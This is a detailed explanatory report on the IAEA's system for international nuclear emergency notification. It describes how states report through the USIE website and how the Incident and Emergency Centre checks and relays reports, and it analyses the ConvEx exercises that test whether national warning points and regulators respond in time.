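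HERCA's fact sheets show how quickly this sort of information ages. When HERCA issued the collection in June 2024, 13 of the 29 national sheets were more than three years old, and the Romanian one dated from March 2016. Austria's responsible ministry has one name in the list of authorities at the front and another on the Austrian sheet. The collection lists France's nuclear regulator and technical institute separately, but France merged them in January 2025. The sheets are background reading that nobody depends on in an emergency, but when a government merges or renames offices, it may also move the duty desk and change its phone number.

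Even if the number is correct, the person who answers may not know what to do. A night officer at a police or civil defence desk could work there for years without seeing a real nuclear alert. When one arrives, the officer might mistake it for a hoax or an exercise, misunderstand the technical English, or leave it for the day shift because it concerns a distant country. A short instruction card at the desk, with the number of the regulator's duty officer and an instruction to call at once even if the message looks unimportant, would prevent many of these mistakes. Supervisors would have to repeat the training regularly, since the people who attended the last course may have moved on.

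The third failure occurs inside the country, when the warning point answers and understands the message but cannot reach its own Competent Authority. It may have an old phone number for the authority, or the authority may have nobody on call at weekends. The IAEA's test call to the warning point would not reveal this, because the call goes no further than the desk that answers it. A better test would require the Competent Authority itself to reply. In ConvEx-1, the simplest of the drills, the Competent Authority and the IEC must establish contact within a set time, according to the IAEA's *EPR Insights*.

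States with one office for all the roles avoid this handover, but they can still lose time if the duty officer has to wait for a director or minister to approve a reply. A government can reduce that delay by deciding beforehand what the officer may confirm without approval, such as whether an emergency has been declared and at which plant.

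## USIE: how a report is sent, checked and passed on

A duty officer who has permission to speak for the state reports an emergency to other governments by filling in a form on USIE, the IAEA's secure website and the main channel for emergency messages between governments. Suppose that at three in the morning an officer at a nuclear regulator learns that a power plant has declared a General Emergency, the class in which people outside the site need protection. If everyone takes as long as the operations manual allows, the last foreign government hears at seven, four hours later.

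The IAEA had been developing USIE since 2009 and launched it in June 2011, during the response to the Fukushima Daiichi accident, according to World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications*. This was an awkward time for officials around the world to learn a new system, but watching two separate websites, as they had done before, is also most inconvenient during a long emergency. The IAEA says in its fact sheet *USIE* that the site has operated without interruption for 20 years, which must include the 2002 emergency website that USIE replaced.

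### Who can log in

Only officials designated by a member state or international organisation can use USIE, and what they can see and do depends on their role. A night officer at a National Warning Point mainly needs to see incoming alerts. An officer at a Competent Authority for domestic emergencies also needs to send reports. An INES national officer submits severity ratings, and the state's administrator keeps its contact details correct. Contact points under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material can also use the site to notify the IAEA of incidents such as thefts.

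Separate roles limit the damage from a stolen password. Someone who broke into a read-only account could see confidential reports but not announce a meltdown in the state's name.

The IAEA requires officers to log in with a password and a second proof of identity, a safeguard known as two-factor authentication. On many websites the second proof is a code from a device that the user carries. Requiring it makes it much harder for an outsider to send a false report, but it can lock out an officer who has lost the device or left it at home. Each desk therefore needs several people with working accounts, and officers need to know how to report by other means if they cannot log in.

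In its brochure of around 2020, the IAEA reported more than 1,400 users and more than 270 contact points in member states, or about five users per contact point. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, so five accounts would be just enough for everyone on the rota to have one. But the users also include staff of international organisations, and the number per contact point may vary widely between countries. Some desks probably have too few accounts, and staff there may be tempted to share a login. If they do, the IEC can still tell which office sent a report but not which person to ask about it.

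### The report forms

The site has separate forms for different purposes:

- The General Emergency form is for the most serious class of emergency at a nuclear facility.
- The standard report form is for other events, such as a missing radioactive source, and for later updates.
- The information request form is for questions to another state, for example whether a rumoured accident has really happened.
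- The assistance request form is for states that need experts or equipment from abroad.

The officer in the example would choose the General Emergency form. A foreign reader can tell from this choice alone that people near the plant may need protection, even if half the fields are still empty. This makes it easier to send an incomplete report, which is all the Early Notification Convention requires at first. An officer who knows what happened, where and when can submit the form and add the weather forecast and estimated release later.

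Standard forms also help people who work in a second language. A police officer with limited English might struggle with a page of technical prose but can learn in advance which fields give the plant's name and the time. Missing information is also easier to notice in a form than in a letter. If the field for protective measures is empty, the reader knows to ask about them.

The assistance form is useful because vague requests waste time. A government that asks for "medical help" might need surgeons who can treat radiation burns, or a laboratory that can estimate doses from blood samples. The Assistance Convention requires the requesting state to specify the scope and type of help it needs. Through USIE, the state can send a standardised request to RANET, the IAEA's register of specialists and equipment. Other governments can then compare the request with what they have.

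### The treaty box

A report also has a yes/no box in which the state declares whether it is an official notification under the Early Notification Convention. A state that answers "yes" accepts that the accident meets the treaty's conditions. If the answer is "no", the report is an advisory message, which the treaty did not require.

States can therefore use the same form for both legally required and voluntary reports. Without the box, a government might hesitate to report a minor event because other states could take it as an admission that radiation was about to cross the border. Japan's messages after the January 2024 earthquake were voluntary.

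The disadvantage is that the box has only two options, and in the first hour a state often does not know yet which one is right. A state that is unsure can tick "no", report at once and send a treaty notification later if the situation gets worse. This is better than waiting for lawyers to agree. But a foreign official may read the "no" as reassurance, when the government has only decided that the treaty does not apply so far. A government may also prefer "no" because it sounds less alarming. Foreign readers should pay more attention to the emergency class and the condition of the plant than to the box.

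The answer does matter legally, because the IAEA must relay a treaty notification to other governments at once, whereas the state has more control over who sees an advisory message.

### Who can read a report

The state can choose among three levels of sharing for its information: the IAEA only, authorities only, or the public.

A state might choose "IAEA only" if thieves have stolen a radioactive source and the police do not want them to know what investigators have found. It might also want the agency's advice on a confusing event before worrying other countries. The choice makes no sense for a treaty notification, which the IAEA has to forward. It also keeps neighbouring governments from preparing for the danger, so a state that uses it should decide when it will review the restriction.

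With "authorities only", the official contact points of other governments and the relevant international organisations can read the report. This suits the first hours of a reactor accident, when specialists abroad need details that the country where it happened is not yet ready to explain to the public. But it does not guarantee secrecy. USIE has about 1,500 users. If all of them could open a report, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 78 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a government should have a public statement ready soon after it sends a serious report.

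The IAEA can use information shared at the public level in its own statements. This matters most when the news is good. If inspectors find no damage after an earthquake but the report is confidential, only the government offices that receive it can be reassured by it.

Some details, such as how a plant guards its fuel or where the police are looking for a stolen source, are too sensitive even for a report that only authorities can read. The state can put these in the form's encrypted field and share the rest of the report more widely. The IAEA also encrypts the information that users exchange and store on the site. Encryption protects against someone who intercepts a message or steals a copy of the database, but an authorised reader can still pass on what they read.

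### How the IEC checks a report

When the report arrives, the IEC acknowledges receipt to the sender. It then has to authenticate and verify the report.

Authentication means confirming that the report came from a contact point. Submission through USIE is strong evidence of this, because the sender had to log in with a personal account and a second proof of identity. A fax is much weaker evidence, since anyone can put a regulator's name at the top of a page. The safe way to authenticate a fax is to call the regulator on the number in the official contact list, because a number printed on the fax could be an impostor's.

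Verification means confirming that the IEC has understood the report properly, because a small error can change its meaning. Suppose the officer reports a radiation level of 5 millisieverts per hour near the plant but types "microsieverts", a unit one thousand times smaller. Someone standing outdoors would receive the average yearly dose from natural sources, about 2.4 millisieverts, in about half an hour, but based on the report it would seem to take 20 days. A short call to the officer could reveal the mistake before other governments decided that the situation was harmless.

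Time zones can also cause confusion. According to Energy Jobline, the earthquake in Japan on 1 January 2024 struck at 07:10 Coordinated Universal Time, which was 16:10 in Japan and 08:10 in Vienna. An officer who took 16:10 as Vienna time would easily have spotted the error, because that time was still hours away. A mistake of one or two hours would be harder to notice and could ruin a forecast of where a plume will go.

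Neither check shows that the state's account is true. Suppose a radiation monitor at the plant loses power and misses a release, so the plant's managers tell the regulator that no radioactive material has escaped. The regulator reports this in good faith. The IEC correctly confirms that the report came from the regulator and that the regulator meant "no release", then passes the false statement on to other governments. A report from a government that was lying could pass both checks in the same way.

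The word "verified" can therefore mislead people who do not know how the manual uses it. In its brochure, the IAEA writes that countries in an emergency need "quick, authoritative and verified information". Most readers would probably take that to mean that somebody has checked the facts. To check whether a report is true, a government has to compare it with other evidence, such as data from the plant or the readings on the IAEA's radiation map, IRMIS.

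Some information reaches readers without even these two checks. More than 90 INES national officers in over 70 countries are authorised to post severity ratings and updates themselves, apparently without the IEC authenticating or verifying each one. The readings in IRMIS also come directly from states. A wrong reading is more serious than a wrong rating, which mostly embarrasses the country that posted it, because it could mislead a neighbouring government about where the plume is. Specialists should compare an unusual reading with those from nearby stations before relying on it.

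### How the alert goes out

Users may not see a new report on the website right away, so USIE alerts them by email, fax or text message. They can then log in to read it in full.

The channels suit different offices. Email works well for a regulator in the daytime, but at night it may sit unread or end up in a spam folder. A text message is more likely to wake a specialist on call at home, but it doesn't help a police or civil defence desk if the phone belongs to someone who is off duty. A fax goes to the desk instead of a person, so it suits offices that work in shifts better.

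Sending an alert by email, fax and text message reduces the risk that a country misses it. If each channel independently failed one time in ten, about 17 out of 170 states would miss an alert sent through only one channel. With all three, each state's chance of missing it would fall to one in 1,000, and usually every state would receive it. But real failures often have a common cause, such as a power cut or nobody being on duty, so all three channels may fail together. Successful delivery also does not prove that anybody has read the alert.

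Fax is also the backup when the accident state cannot submit its report online. Even a website that worked 99.9 per cent of the time would be unavailable for almost nine hours a year. And even when USIE is working, an earthquake that damages a nuclear plant may also cut the regulator's internet connection.

To use this backup, the officer needs to have ready blank paper copies of the forms, the IEC's emergency fax and phone numbers, and a telephone that still works. USIE also contains the up-to-date database of official contact points, so an office that loses access to the site loses the easiest way to look up a foreign regulator's number. A printed copy beside the night desk solves this problem, but someone has to replace it when the details change.

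### The first four hours

The operations manual sets a target time for each step. The table applies these targets to the example, in which the regulator learns of the General Emergency at 3 a.m., and shows the latest time each step would be complete.

| Time since the state learned of the emergency | Clock time in the example | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 03:00 | The state learns of the General Emergency |
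| 1:00 | 04:00 | The state has warned close neighbours directly |
| 2:00 | 05:00 | The state's report has reached the IEC |
| 2:15 | 05:15 | The IEC has acknowledged receipt |
| 2:30 | 05:30 | The IEC has checked the content with the state; a state that has heard nothing telephones the IEC |
| 4:00 | 07:00 | The IEC has told all states |

These are the latest times, and a well-prepared state can report much sooner. If the officer submits the report after 30 minutes and the IEC takes as long as the targets allow, all states hear by 2:30. Filling in the form should not take two hours, but the regulator may first have to confirm the news with the plant, inform its own government, warn close neighbours and translate the details into English. Japan sent its first message little more than an hour after the January 2024 earthquake, although there was no General Emergency.

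The rule about telephoning at 2:30 covers reports that get lost on the way to Vienna. The IEC does not know to look for a missing report, so only the sender can notice that no acknowledgement has arrived. If the officer submits a report at 2:00 and it gets lost, the call at 2:30 reveals the problem and leaves the IEC 90 minutes to tell other governments by 4:00. Without the call, the officer might assume that other governments knew about the accident when they did not.

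The IEC has the same 90 minutes after checking the content of a report that arrives normally. A website can send an alert to 1,500 people almost at once, so most of that time is spare unless something goes wrong. If the IEC had to send every alert by fax, at two minutes each, reaching 170 states would take 5 hours and 40 minutes on one line, or 85 minutes on four, which would just meet the target. The spare time also allows for a second call to the accident state if the first answer was unclear.

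### Why neighbours need a separate warning

Four hours is fast enough for most of the world. Radioactive material from Chernobyl, for example, took about two days to reach the Swedish nuclear plant where staff detected it. But four hours can be much too long for people who live just across the border from a plant.

In a wind of 5 metres per second, a plume travels 18 kilometres in an hour. Suppose the release begins three hours after the state learns of the emergency. The plume reaches a city 72 kilometres away four hours later, at 7:00 on the emergency clock. The alert from Vienna has arrived by 4:00, which leaves the city three hours to act. But the plume reaches a foreign town 10 kilometres from the plant at about 3:33, so an alert at 4:00 comes almost half an hour too late. A direct warning at 1:00 gives the town two and a half hours.

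If the release began as soon as the state learned of the emergency, the plume would reach the town in 33 minutes and even the direct warning could come too late. Serious reactor accidents usually take longer to develop, because the fuel has to overheat and radioactive material has to get through several barriers. The operator should declare a General Emergency as soon as it sees that a release is likely. If it waits until monitors outside the plant detect radiation, even the shortest time limit for sending messages cannot recover the lost time.

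The targets also exclude any delay before the state learns of the emergency or after foreign warning points receive the alert. Suppose the plant loses cooling at 2:00 a.m., takes 45 minutes to recognise a General Emergency and needs another 15 minutes to reach the regulator. The regulator learns of it at 3:00, and the last foreign warning points receive the alert at 7:00. If one of them needs half an hour to reach its Competent Authority, the first specialist in that country reads the report at 7:30, five and a half hours after the cooling failed, even though everyone met the targets.

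A neighbouring country can shorten this delay by arranging for the plant or the local authorities to call it directly. Such a call may be less complete than the report on USIE, and the people who receive it may have to act before the IEC has checked anything. The two countries therefore need to agree beforehand on who will call, how to recognise a genuine call and what to do when it comes.

### Updates after the first report

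After the first notice, foreign specialists need to know how the accident is developing. The manual's text sets a four-hour limit for the accident state to provide this follow-up information, but its table of response times gives two hours.

This may be only an editing error, but it could matter in practice. If time is counted from the first report's arrival in Vienna at 2:00, the table's two-hour limit requires more information by 4:00, just when the last governments hear about the accident. Their specialists could then find some details already on the site. Under the text's four-hour limit, they might have only the first brief notice until 6:00. The discrepancy could also cause arguments after an emergency, because an update provided after three hours would be on time according to the text but late according to the table.

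Until the IAEA corrects this, states should use two hours in their own procedures, since that satisfies both versions. An update can be brief. Even a report that nothing has changed is useful, because without it other governments cannot tell whether the reactor is stable or the regulator is too busy to send an update.

Prompt updates also save the regulator time. If 30 governments each telephoned to ask whether a release had begun, and each call took ten minutes, one officer would spend five hours answering them. The regulator can instead answer them all with one update on USIE, which also gives every government the same explanation. An officer who repeated it 30 times would probably vary the wording.

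### Practice and changes to the site

Many officials use the site too rarely to learn it from real emergencies. The IAEA therefore runs two other versions of USIE, one for exercises and one for training, and offers a user's manual, courses and webinars. The exercise version mirrors the real site, so officials can practise with the same forms and procedures. States can also use it for their own national or regional exercises. The ConvEx drills have their own response-time targets.

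Keeping exercises on a separate site reduces the risk that someone mistakes a simulated accident for a real one. But people can more easily use the wrong site when the two look alike. In January 2020, an emergency official in Ontario mistook the province's live alert system for its training version and sent the public a warning about the Pickering nuclear plant. The opposite mistake could be worse on USIE, because an officer who entered a real emergency on the exercise site might believe that the report had gone out, while no government treated it as genuine. The rule about telephoning when there is no acknowledgement would help here too, provided that the exercise site did not send its own acknowledgement.

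According to the IAEA, Elena Buglova, then head of the IEC, said after one update to USIE that states could share information faster and that the site protected it better. USIE had more than 1,200 users at the time and has since grown to more than 1,500. This growth means that more offices can receive an alert, but also that there are more accounts to keep secure and to remove when their owners change jobs.

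Updates to the site can cause trouble for people who seldom log in. An officer who last used it a year ago may find that the password has expired, the second proof of identity is on an old phone, or a button has moved. These problems are easy to fix during the day with a colleague nearby, but at night they could use up much of the hour that the state has to warn its neighbours. Every officer on the night rota should therefore log in and open a blank form after each change to the site.

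## ConvEx-1 and ConvEx-2: testing whether states answer and can report

In ConvEx-1, the simplest of its three levels of exercise, the IAEA sends a message and sees who answers. It cannot learn this from its list of accounts, because an officer with a working login can still miss an alert. In ConvEx-2, officials practise a particular task, such as filling in a report form, asking for foreign help or answering journalists. The agency organises about five ConvEx exercises a year, according to its *International Exercise Builds Resilience for Emergency Preparedness*, though the number varies. Between July 2020 and June 2021 it ran at least seven ConvEx-2 exercises.

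### ConvEx-1: answering a test message

In ConvEx-1a and ConvEx-1b, the IEC sends a test message to the contact points of states. It announces a 14-day window beforehand but keeps the day and hour secret. Two offices in each state then have to answer, with different deadlines:

| Drill | National Warning Point | Competent Authority for emergencies abroad |
|---|---|---|
| ConvEx-1a | 30 minutes | Next working day |
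| ConvEx-1b | 30 minutes | 2 hours (target) |

The shorter deadline for the Competent Authority makes 1b much harder outside office hours. Suppose a message arrives at 18:00 on a Friday. A police officer at the warning point acknowledges it at 18:20 and leaves a note for the nuclear regulator, whose staff reply on Monday afternoon. The state has met both deadlines of 1a, although its specialists took almost three days to react. In 1b they would have to reply by 20:00 on Friday, so the regulator would need someone on call and the police officer would need that person's number.

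ConvEx-1a, the easier drill, is still useful because it helps locate a fault. A state that passes 1a but fails 1b probably has correct contact details but nobody on call at the regulator. If it fails both, the listed number may be wrong, or the message may have gone to a fax machine that nobody monitors.

Even two hours is a long time in a fast accident. The manual allows another four hours for telling all governments, which brings the total to six. That is too long for countries close to the plant unless their neighbour warns them directly.

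ConvEx-1c lets states test the IAEA. A contact point sends a message to the IEC and checks that the centre replies. The manual gives the centre 15 minutes to acknowledge a report in a real emergency, so the state can compare the response time with that limit. The exercise also tests the state's own equipment, since a missing reply may be due to a problem at the IEC or to one at the contact point, such as a phone that cannot dial abroad or an expired password.

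### Published results

The most useful result would be the share of contact points that answered in time, by year and region, but few such figures are public. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2021), the Director General's report on the year to June 2021, gives the number of participants in several ConvEx-2 exercises but no response rates for ConvEx-1. The emergency chapter of the IAEA annual report for 2021 has none either.

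One reason is that the IAEA puts the overall statistics on USIE, where only designated officials can read them, and sends each state's detailed results only to that state. Keeping the detailed results confidential makes sense, because a list of countries where nobody answers at night would embarrass their governments, and since participation is voluntary, they could drop out. The list might also help someone planning to smuggle a stolen radioactive source across a border.

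These objections hardly apply to averages. If the IAEA announced that 78 per cent of warning points in a large region had answered within 30 minutes, nobody could tell which ones had failed. Officials in every member state with a USIE account can presumably see such figures anyway. Publishing them would let legislators ask their governments how their own countries had done. It would also help people outside the nuclear field judge how well a system like this works before they copy it.

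A published rate would need explanation, however, because it depends on which states the IAEA counts. If 170 states have a warning point, 110 take part in a drill and 99 answer in time, the success rate is 90 per cent among participants but 58 per cent among all 170. The rate in a real alert would probably lie between the two. Some of the 60 absent states may have excellent night desks and no time for exercises. But a government that knows its night desk is unreliable has more reason to stay away, so the rate among participants is likely to be too high.

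The hour of the test also affects comparisons between regions. When it is ten in the morning in Vienna in winter, it is four in the morning in New York and six in the evening in Tokyo. If the IEC sent its message at that time, the test would be easier for European offices than for American ones. Results from several drills at different hours would make the comparison fairer.

### What an acknowledgement shows

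The two 14-day windows cover less than 8 per cent of the year, so a real emergency is much more likely to happen when nobody expects a test. Before a window opens, a sensible supervisor checks the phone numbers, renews the passwords and reminds the night staff what to do, which means the response rate measures how the offices perform when they are best prepared.

These preparations may nonetheless be the most valuable result of the drill. By announcing a date range, the IAEA gets offices around the world to check their own equipment, with almost no effort of its own. The window is also too long for much cheating, because it contains 42 eight-hour shifts and few offices could put their best officer on all of them.

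An unannounced test would be a better measure, but an officer might mistake it for a real alert, and some governments would resent it. A compromise would be to announce a three-month window for the test. Officers would know that a test was coming, but it would be impractical for states to keep special arrangements in place for the whole period.

A prompt acknowledgement shows that someone read the message and knew how to reply, but not that they understood it. The IEC could easily check understanding by including a short fictional report in the test message and asking for one fact from it, such as whether radioactive material had already escaped. An officer with weak English would then have to find a colleague who could help, as in a real emergency.

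The Competent Authority's reply in 1b also tests the handover between the two offices, but it does not test whether the specialists could interpret a plume forecast or whether a minister would follow their advice. The drill covers only incoming messages, so it cannot show whether a government would promptly report its own accident.

### Why one year of tests says little about one office

With two tests a year, luck has a large effect on an office's record. The following figures are illustrative, not IAEA results. They assume that each office takes 1a and 1b once a year and that its chance of answering in time does not change.

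| Share of alerts the office answers in time | Chance of passing both tests in one year | Chance of passing all ten tests in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 90 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 64 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

An office that answers only 80 per cent of alerts is performing poorly, but it will pass both of a year's tests 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so its record will be perfect in most years. A good office that answers 95 per cent of alerts will fail at least one test in about one year out of ten, and its government might then reorganise an office that works well.

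An office that answers 80 per cent of tests would have to be tested 14 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. That would take seven years at the present rate, by which time most of the staff may have changed, or 14 months with monthly tests. The IAEA already tests some partners more often, through quarterly drills with the World Meteorological Organization's forecasting centres. A monthly message to every warning point would take each night officer a minute or two, although officers who receive too many tests may start to acknowledge them without reading them.

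The same drill is far more informative about the system as a whole. If 170 offices each had an 80 per cent chance of answering, about 136 would answer, and luck would usually change the total by no more than ten either way. A single test would therefore measure the average response rate to within about six percentage points. This is another reason to publish the averages, which are the most reliable figures ConvEx-1 produces.

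Real offices fail in patterns, whereas the illustration assumes they fail at random. A regulator that staffs its phone only from nine to five would pass every weekday morning test for ten years and still fail every test at night. The IEC can find such an office only by sending some of its messages outside local office hours, and a failed test at 3 a.m. should worry a government more than one at noon.

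### ConvEx-2a: filling in the forms

In ConvEx-2a, Competent Authorities practise completing the USIE report forms for a simulated emergency, which is much harder than acknowledging a report from another state.

An invented case shows how much judgement this can take. Thieves steal a van near a border. In the back is a radiography source, a small capsule of highly radioactive metal that engineers use to inspect welds. The officer at the Competent Authority has to make several choices:

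- The standard report form is the right one, because there is no emergency at a nuclear facility.
- The answer in the treaty box is probably "no". The capsule is sealed, so no release has happened or is likely. The answer could change if the thieves cut the capsule open.
- Sharing the report with authorities only would let the neighbouring country look for the van. But scrap dealers and passers-by also need to know that they must not pick up the capsule, which is a reason to make a description of it public.
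- The area where the police are searching belongs in the encrypted field.

Two states could both submit this form on time and make very different mistakes. One might choose the right form but omit the description of the capsule, while the other might reveal to the thieves where the police were looking. An examiner who knows the scenario can point out such mistakes to each state. This feedback is more useful than the result of a ConvEx-1 drill, which is little more than a pass or a fail.

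A form exercise is still easier than reporting a real accident. The officer reads a prepared scenario, whereas in an accident the facts arrive in pieces and some are wrong. A harder exercise would release the facts in instalments, so that the officer had to send an incomplete report and correct it later. The officer may also be able to submit the exercise form without approval from a director or minister, which in a real emergency could take longer to get than the report takes to write. States that want a realistic result should include the approval step and time it.

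In an exercise, states would do better to have whoever is next on the on-call rota fill in the form. If the regulator's most experienced specialist does it at ten in the morning, the state learns little about how the colleague who would have to do it at night would manage.

Officials can prepare for this in courses. The IAEA held three online workshops on reporting and assistance between July 2020 and May 2021, and another in February 2021 for four United States bodies: the Department of Energy, the Department of State, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Even a country with a large nuclear industry and long experience evidently needs to practise coordinating its own offices. States can also organise drills themselves. The IAEA and its member states used the exercise version of USIE for 80 exercises in the year to June 2021, and most of these cannot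 have been ConvEx drills.

### Asking for help and responding to a foreign accident

The other ConvEx-2 exercises involve more people and more preparation. The IAEA has published participation figures for several of them:

| Exercise | Date | What participants practised | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvEx-2b | March 2020 | Requesting and offering help | 35 countries |
| ConvEx-2c | December 2020 | Responding to a simulated accident in Finland | 80 states, 8 international organisations |
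| ConvEx-2b | March 2021 | Requesting and offering help | 29 states and 5 organisations as helpers, 18 states as requesters |
| ConvEx-2f | June 2021 | Joint public communication | The IAEA and 6 international organisations |
| ConvEx-2c | October 2023 | Responding to a simulated accident in Romania | 62 countries and organisations |
| ConvEx-2g | February 2025 | Public communication about a simulated accident in Belgium | 28 countries |

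In ConvEx-2b, some states play the victims of an emergency and ask for help, while others review the requests and decide what they could offer. The March 2020 exercise ran for three days in the first weeks of the COVID-19 lockdowns. *Preparing to Assist in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Under all Circumstances* (Tarsitano, 2020) argued that emergency exercises should include such unlikely and difficult conditions. A year later, the IAEA reported record participation, with 47 states taking part if none played both roles.

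In ConvEx-2b, a government can offer a team of doctors without finding an aircraft, arranging visas or deciding whether it can spare the doctors, and it can still decline a real request. Real offers also depend on the RANET register, which may be out of date. Seventeen states updated their entries in the year to June 2021, about half of the 33 that had registered resources around 2020. ConvEx-2b can therefore show whether requests are clear and offers match them, but it is weak evidence of how much help would arrive in a real emergency.

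ConvEx-2c tests the response to an emergency that concerns several countries. In the Finnish exercise of December 2020, the participating states reviewed the emergency information and decided how they would protect their populations. The alert system exists to support such decisions, so it would be useful to know how similar they were. If people on one side of a border have to stay indoors while those on the other side carry on as usual, many will conclude that one of the governments is wrong. The IAEA report gives the number of participants but not how far their decisions agreed.

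The Romanian exercise of October 2023 went further, with field teams travelling from Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Israel, Lithuania, Moldova, Norway, the United States and the IAEA. After the simulated release at the Cernavoda nuclear power plant had stopped, they measured radiation from the air and then from cars driving through several cities. Much of their data went onto the IAEA's radiation map, IRMIS, and two of the teams helped Romania decontaminate personnel. The exercise is much stronger evidence than a written offer that these countries can send usable help, at least when they have months to plan the trip.

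Effort varied greatly among the participants, which the total of 62 does not show. In Vienna, 30 IAEA responders kept in contact with 30 countries that had activated their emergency centres. Many of the other participants must therefore have done less, perhaps only reading the reports and deciding what they would have done.

Such exercises are too expensive to stage just for the IAEA. Romania needed 11 months to organise its national exercise, Valahia 2023, which lasted four days and involved more than 1,000 responders and workers. The IAEA added the international part to it. In December 2020, the IAEA had used the Finnish national exercise both for ConvEx-2c and for one of the four full response exercises it runs each year. Because everyone knows the date long in advance, these exercises test how well officials work together but are a poor test of whether they can be reached.

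Petre Min, who heads emergency preparedness at the Romanian nuclear regulator, said the hardest part had been keeping players to the agreed procedures, "with little room for improvisation". An exercise can test procedures only if players follow them. But a real accident may damage the roads or telephone network the procedures rely on, and people will then have to improvise.

ConvEx-2d tests similar things. Greece took part in one such drill, which simulated a nuclear accident over two days in October. According to Protothema's *Greece takes part in simulated nuclear accident drill*, the drill aimed to test how well prepared the IAEA's members were and whether warnings went out in time.

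In ConvEx-2e, the IAEA practises its own analysis of an accident. It held four of these exercises between August 2020 and March 2021, hosted by France, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The agency's experts assess the simulated accident, then review a summary of the situation with the host country before publishing it. That review could be the most difficult step in a real emergency, because a government that has just told its citizens that the reactor is stable will not like the IAEA predicting a radioactive release. A good scenario would lead the IAEA to a more pessimistic forecast than the host's, so that both sides have to practise settling the disagreement quickly.

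### Public communication and the Tihange exercise

Two of the ConvEx-2 exercises deal with what officials tell the public. One of them, ConvEx-2f, is for international organisations. The June 2021 exercise was closer to a rehearsal than a test. Press officers and communication team leaders from the IAEA and six other organisations went through the procedures they would use that October in ConvEx-3, the full-scale exercise.

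ConvEx-2g brings in national authorities. The exercise of 19 February 2025 simulated an accident at the Tihange nuclear power plant in Belgium, about 60 kilometres from the German city of Aachen. Belgium's National Crisis Centre hosted it with support from the country's nuclear regulator. According to the IAEA's *Countering Nuclear Misinformation and Maintaining Public Trust*, the agency invited the emergency contact points of all its member states, and participants came from regulators, plant operators and emergency organisations in 28 countries, roughly one member state in six.

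According to BAPETEN, Indonesia's nuclear regulator, the scenario began with a technical fault at the Tihange 3 reactor at about seven in the morning. The reactor shut down automatically at eight, and Belgium activated its national nuclear emergency plan. Police cars, ambulances and fire engines then appeared around the plant. In a real accident, residents would photograph the vehicles and post the pictures within minutes, probably before any official had explained why they were there.

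The exercise ran from 15:16 to 23:17 in Jakarta (09:16 to 17:17 in Belgium), so BAPETEN's staff spent most of their evening on it. They also issued a press release about the reactor at Tihange. This was realistic because Indonesians with relatives in Belgium would want advice from their own government in their own language, even though no plume from Tihange would threaten Indonesia.

The participants used a social media simulator, a closed website where the IAEA can imitate the public's reaction. The organisers posted misleading radiation levels, false pictures of emergency zones and accusations that officials were hiding the truth. The communication teams had to spot these posts and respond to them while answering journalists and exchanging reports on USIE.

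These falsehoods need different answers. A regulator can refute a false radiation level by publishing real measurements, and it can often show that a picture comes from another place or year. An accusation of a cover-up is harder to refute, because people would expect a government that was hiding something to deny it. Foreign regulators and the IAEA may be more credible if they have their own evidence, such as readings from monitors outside Belgium. If they only repeat the Belgian statement, sceptics can accuse them of joining the cover-up.

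In eight hours the participants published more than 90 press statements and more than 300 social media posts. That averages only about three statements for each of the 28 countries, which is manageable. Making the statements agree is harder. If one country announces that there is "no danger" and another that there is "no danger outside Belgium", a journalist who reads both will ask whether the first country has missed something.

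Carlos Torres-Vidal, the director of the IEC, called the exercise "a stress test for emergency communication". The published results do not show how well the participants did. The IAEA counts their statements and posts, but a team can publish many and still leave a false claim unanswered for hours. A better measure would be the time between each false post and its correction. The organisers wrote the false posts and chose when to release them, so they could calculate this fairly easily and compare it across exercises.

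## ConvEx-3: full simulations of a severe emergency

In ConvEx-3, the largest of the exercises, the IAEA and dozens of governments respond to the same simulated disaster through the day and night. The smaller drills mostly test one task at a time. In a real emergency, the officials who fill in the report form may also have to answer embassies, translate press releases and ask for foreign help. An office that does each task well may still fail when it has to do them all in the same hour. There have been seven ConvEx-3 exercises since 2001. The one in Morocco in 2013 is especially informative because the IAEA published the times when individual messages arrived and went out.

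### Finding a host

A ConvEx-3 starts with a member state that is planning a large national exercise and offers to open it to the world. The IAEA asks for offers at least 18 months ahead and gives states six months to reply. According to the IAEA's report on the 2013 exercise, the host has to meet several conditions:

- It must simulate a significant release of radioactive material that calls for protective actions and affects other countries.
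- Its National Warning Point, the relevant competent authorities and any facility where the accident supposedly happens must all take part.
- The exercise must last at least 24 hours from the first message to the IAEA, and the host must stay in contact with the IEC throughout.
- At least one person must work with the IAEA for 12 months to prepare and evaluate the international part.

Few governments volunteer to host a ConvEx-3 exercise. In July 2010 the IAEA invited states to host the one that Morocco eventually held, and in February 2011 it wrote to South Korea and China encouraging them to apply. The Fukushima accident then delayed the exercise from 2012 to 2013. Morocco offered to host in July 2011. The IAEA asked states with nuclear power programmes to reconsider, but no other state had offered by the March 2012 deadline, and it accepted Morocco's offer that June. The exercise took place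 40 months after the first invitation.

The shortage of hosts was already a familiar problem in July 2005, when national competent authorities met two months after an exercise in Romania. The IAEA's *Report of the Third Meeting* (2005) records their view that the large amount of work needed to prepare, run and evaluate a ConvEx-3 was one of the main obstacles to holding it more often. They settled on one every three to five years. IAEA staff had proposed 2010 for the next one, but the authorities thought that was too late and asked for 2008. South Korea offered to host it, but Mexico eventually did.

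Relying on volunteers probably also makes the results look better, as it does in ConvEx-1. Governments that would struggle or hesitate to report an accident are the least likely to invite the IAEA to observe them in an exercise.

### The script and the players

The organisers write a timetable of invented events, which for the Morocco exercise had 98 entries. Controllers can see the timetable, but the players, who are the officials responding to the emergency, cannot. As the exercise goes on, controllers send the players new information in messages called injects. An inject may be a news report, a radiation reading or a complaint from citrus exporters whose lorries are stuck in the port. Controllers can also use injects to stand in for an organisation that is not taking part, or to move the exercise along if the players stall.

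In 2013 the IAEA wrote injects for individual countries for the first time, because a country far from the accident might otherwise have little to do. Luxembourg agreed to have some of its citizens among the simulated dead and injured. Its officials then had to find out where these people were, whether anyone in Morocco would decontaminate them, and what medical staff should meet them at the airport when they came home.

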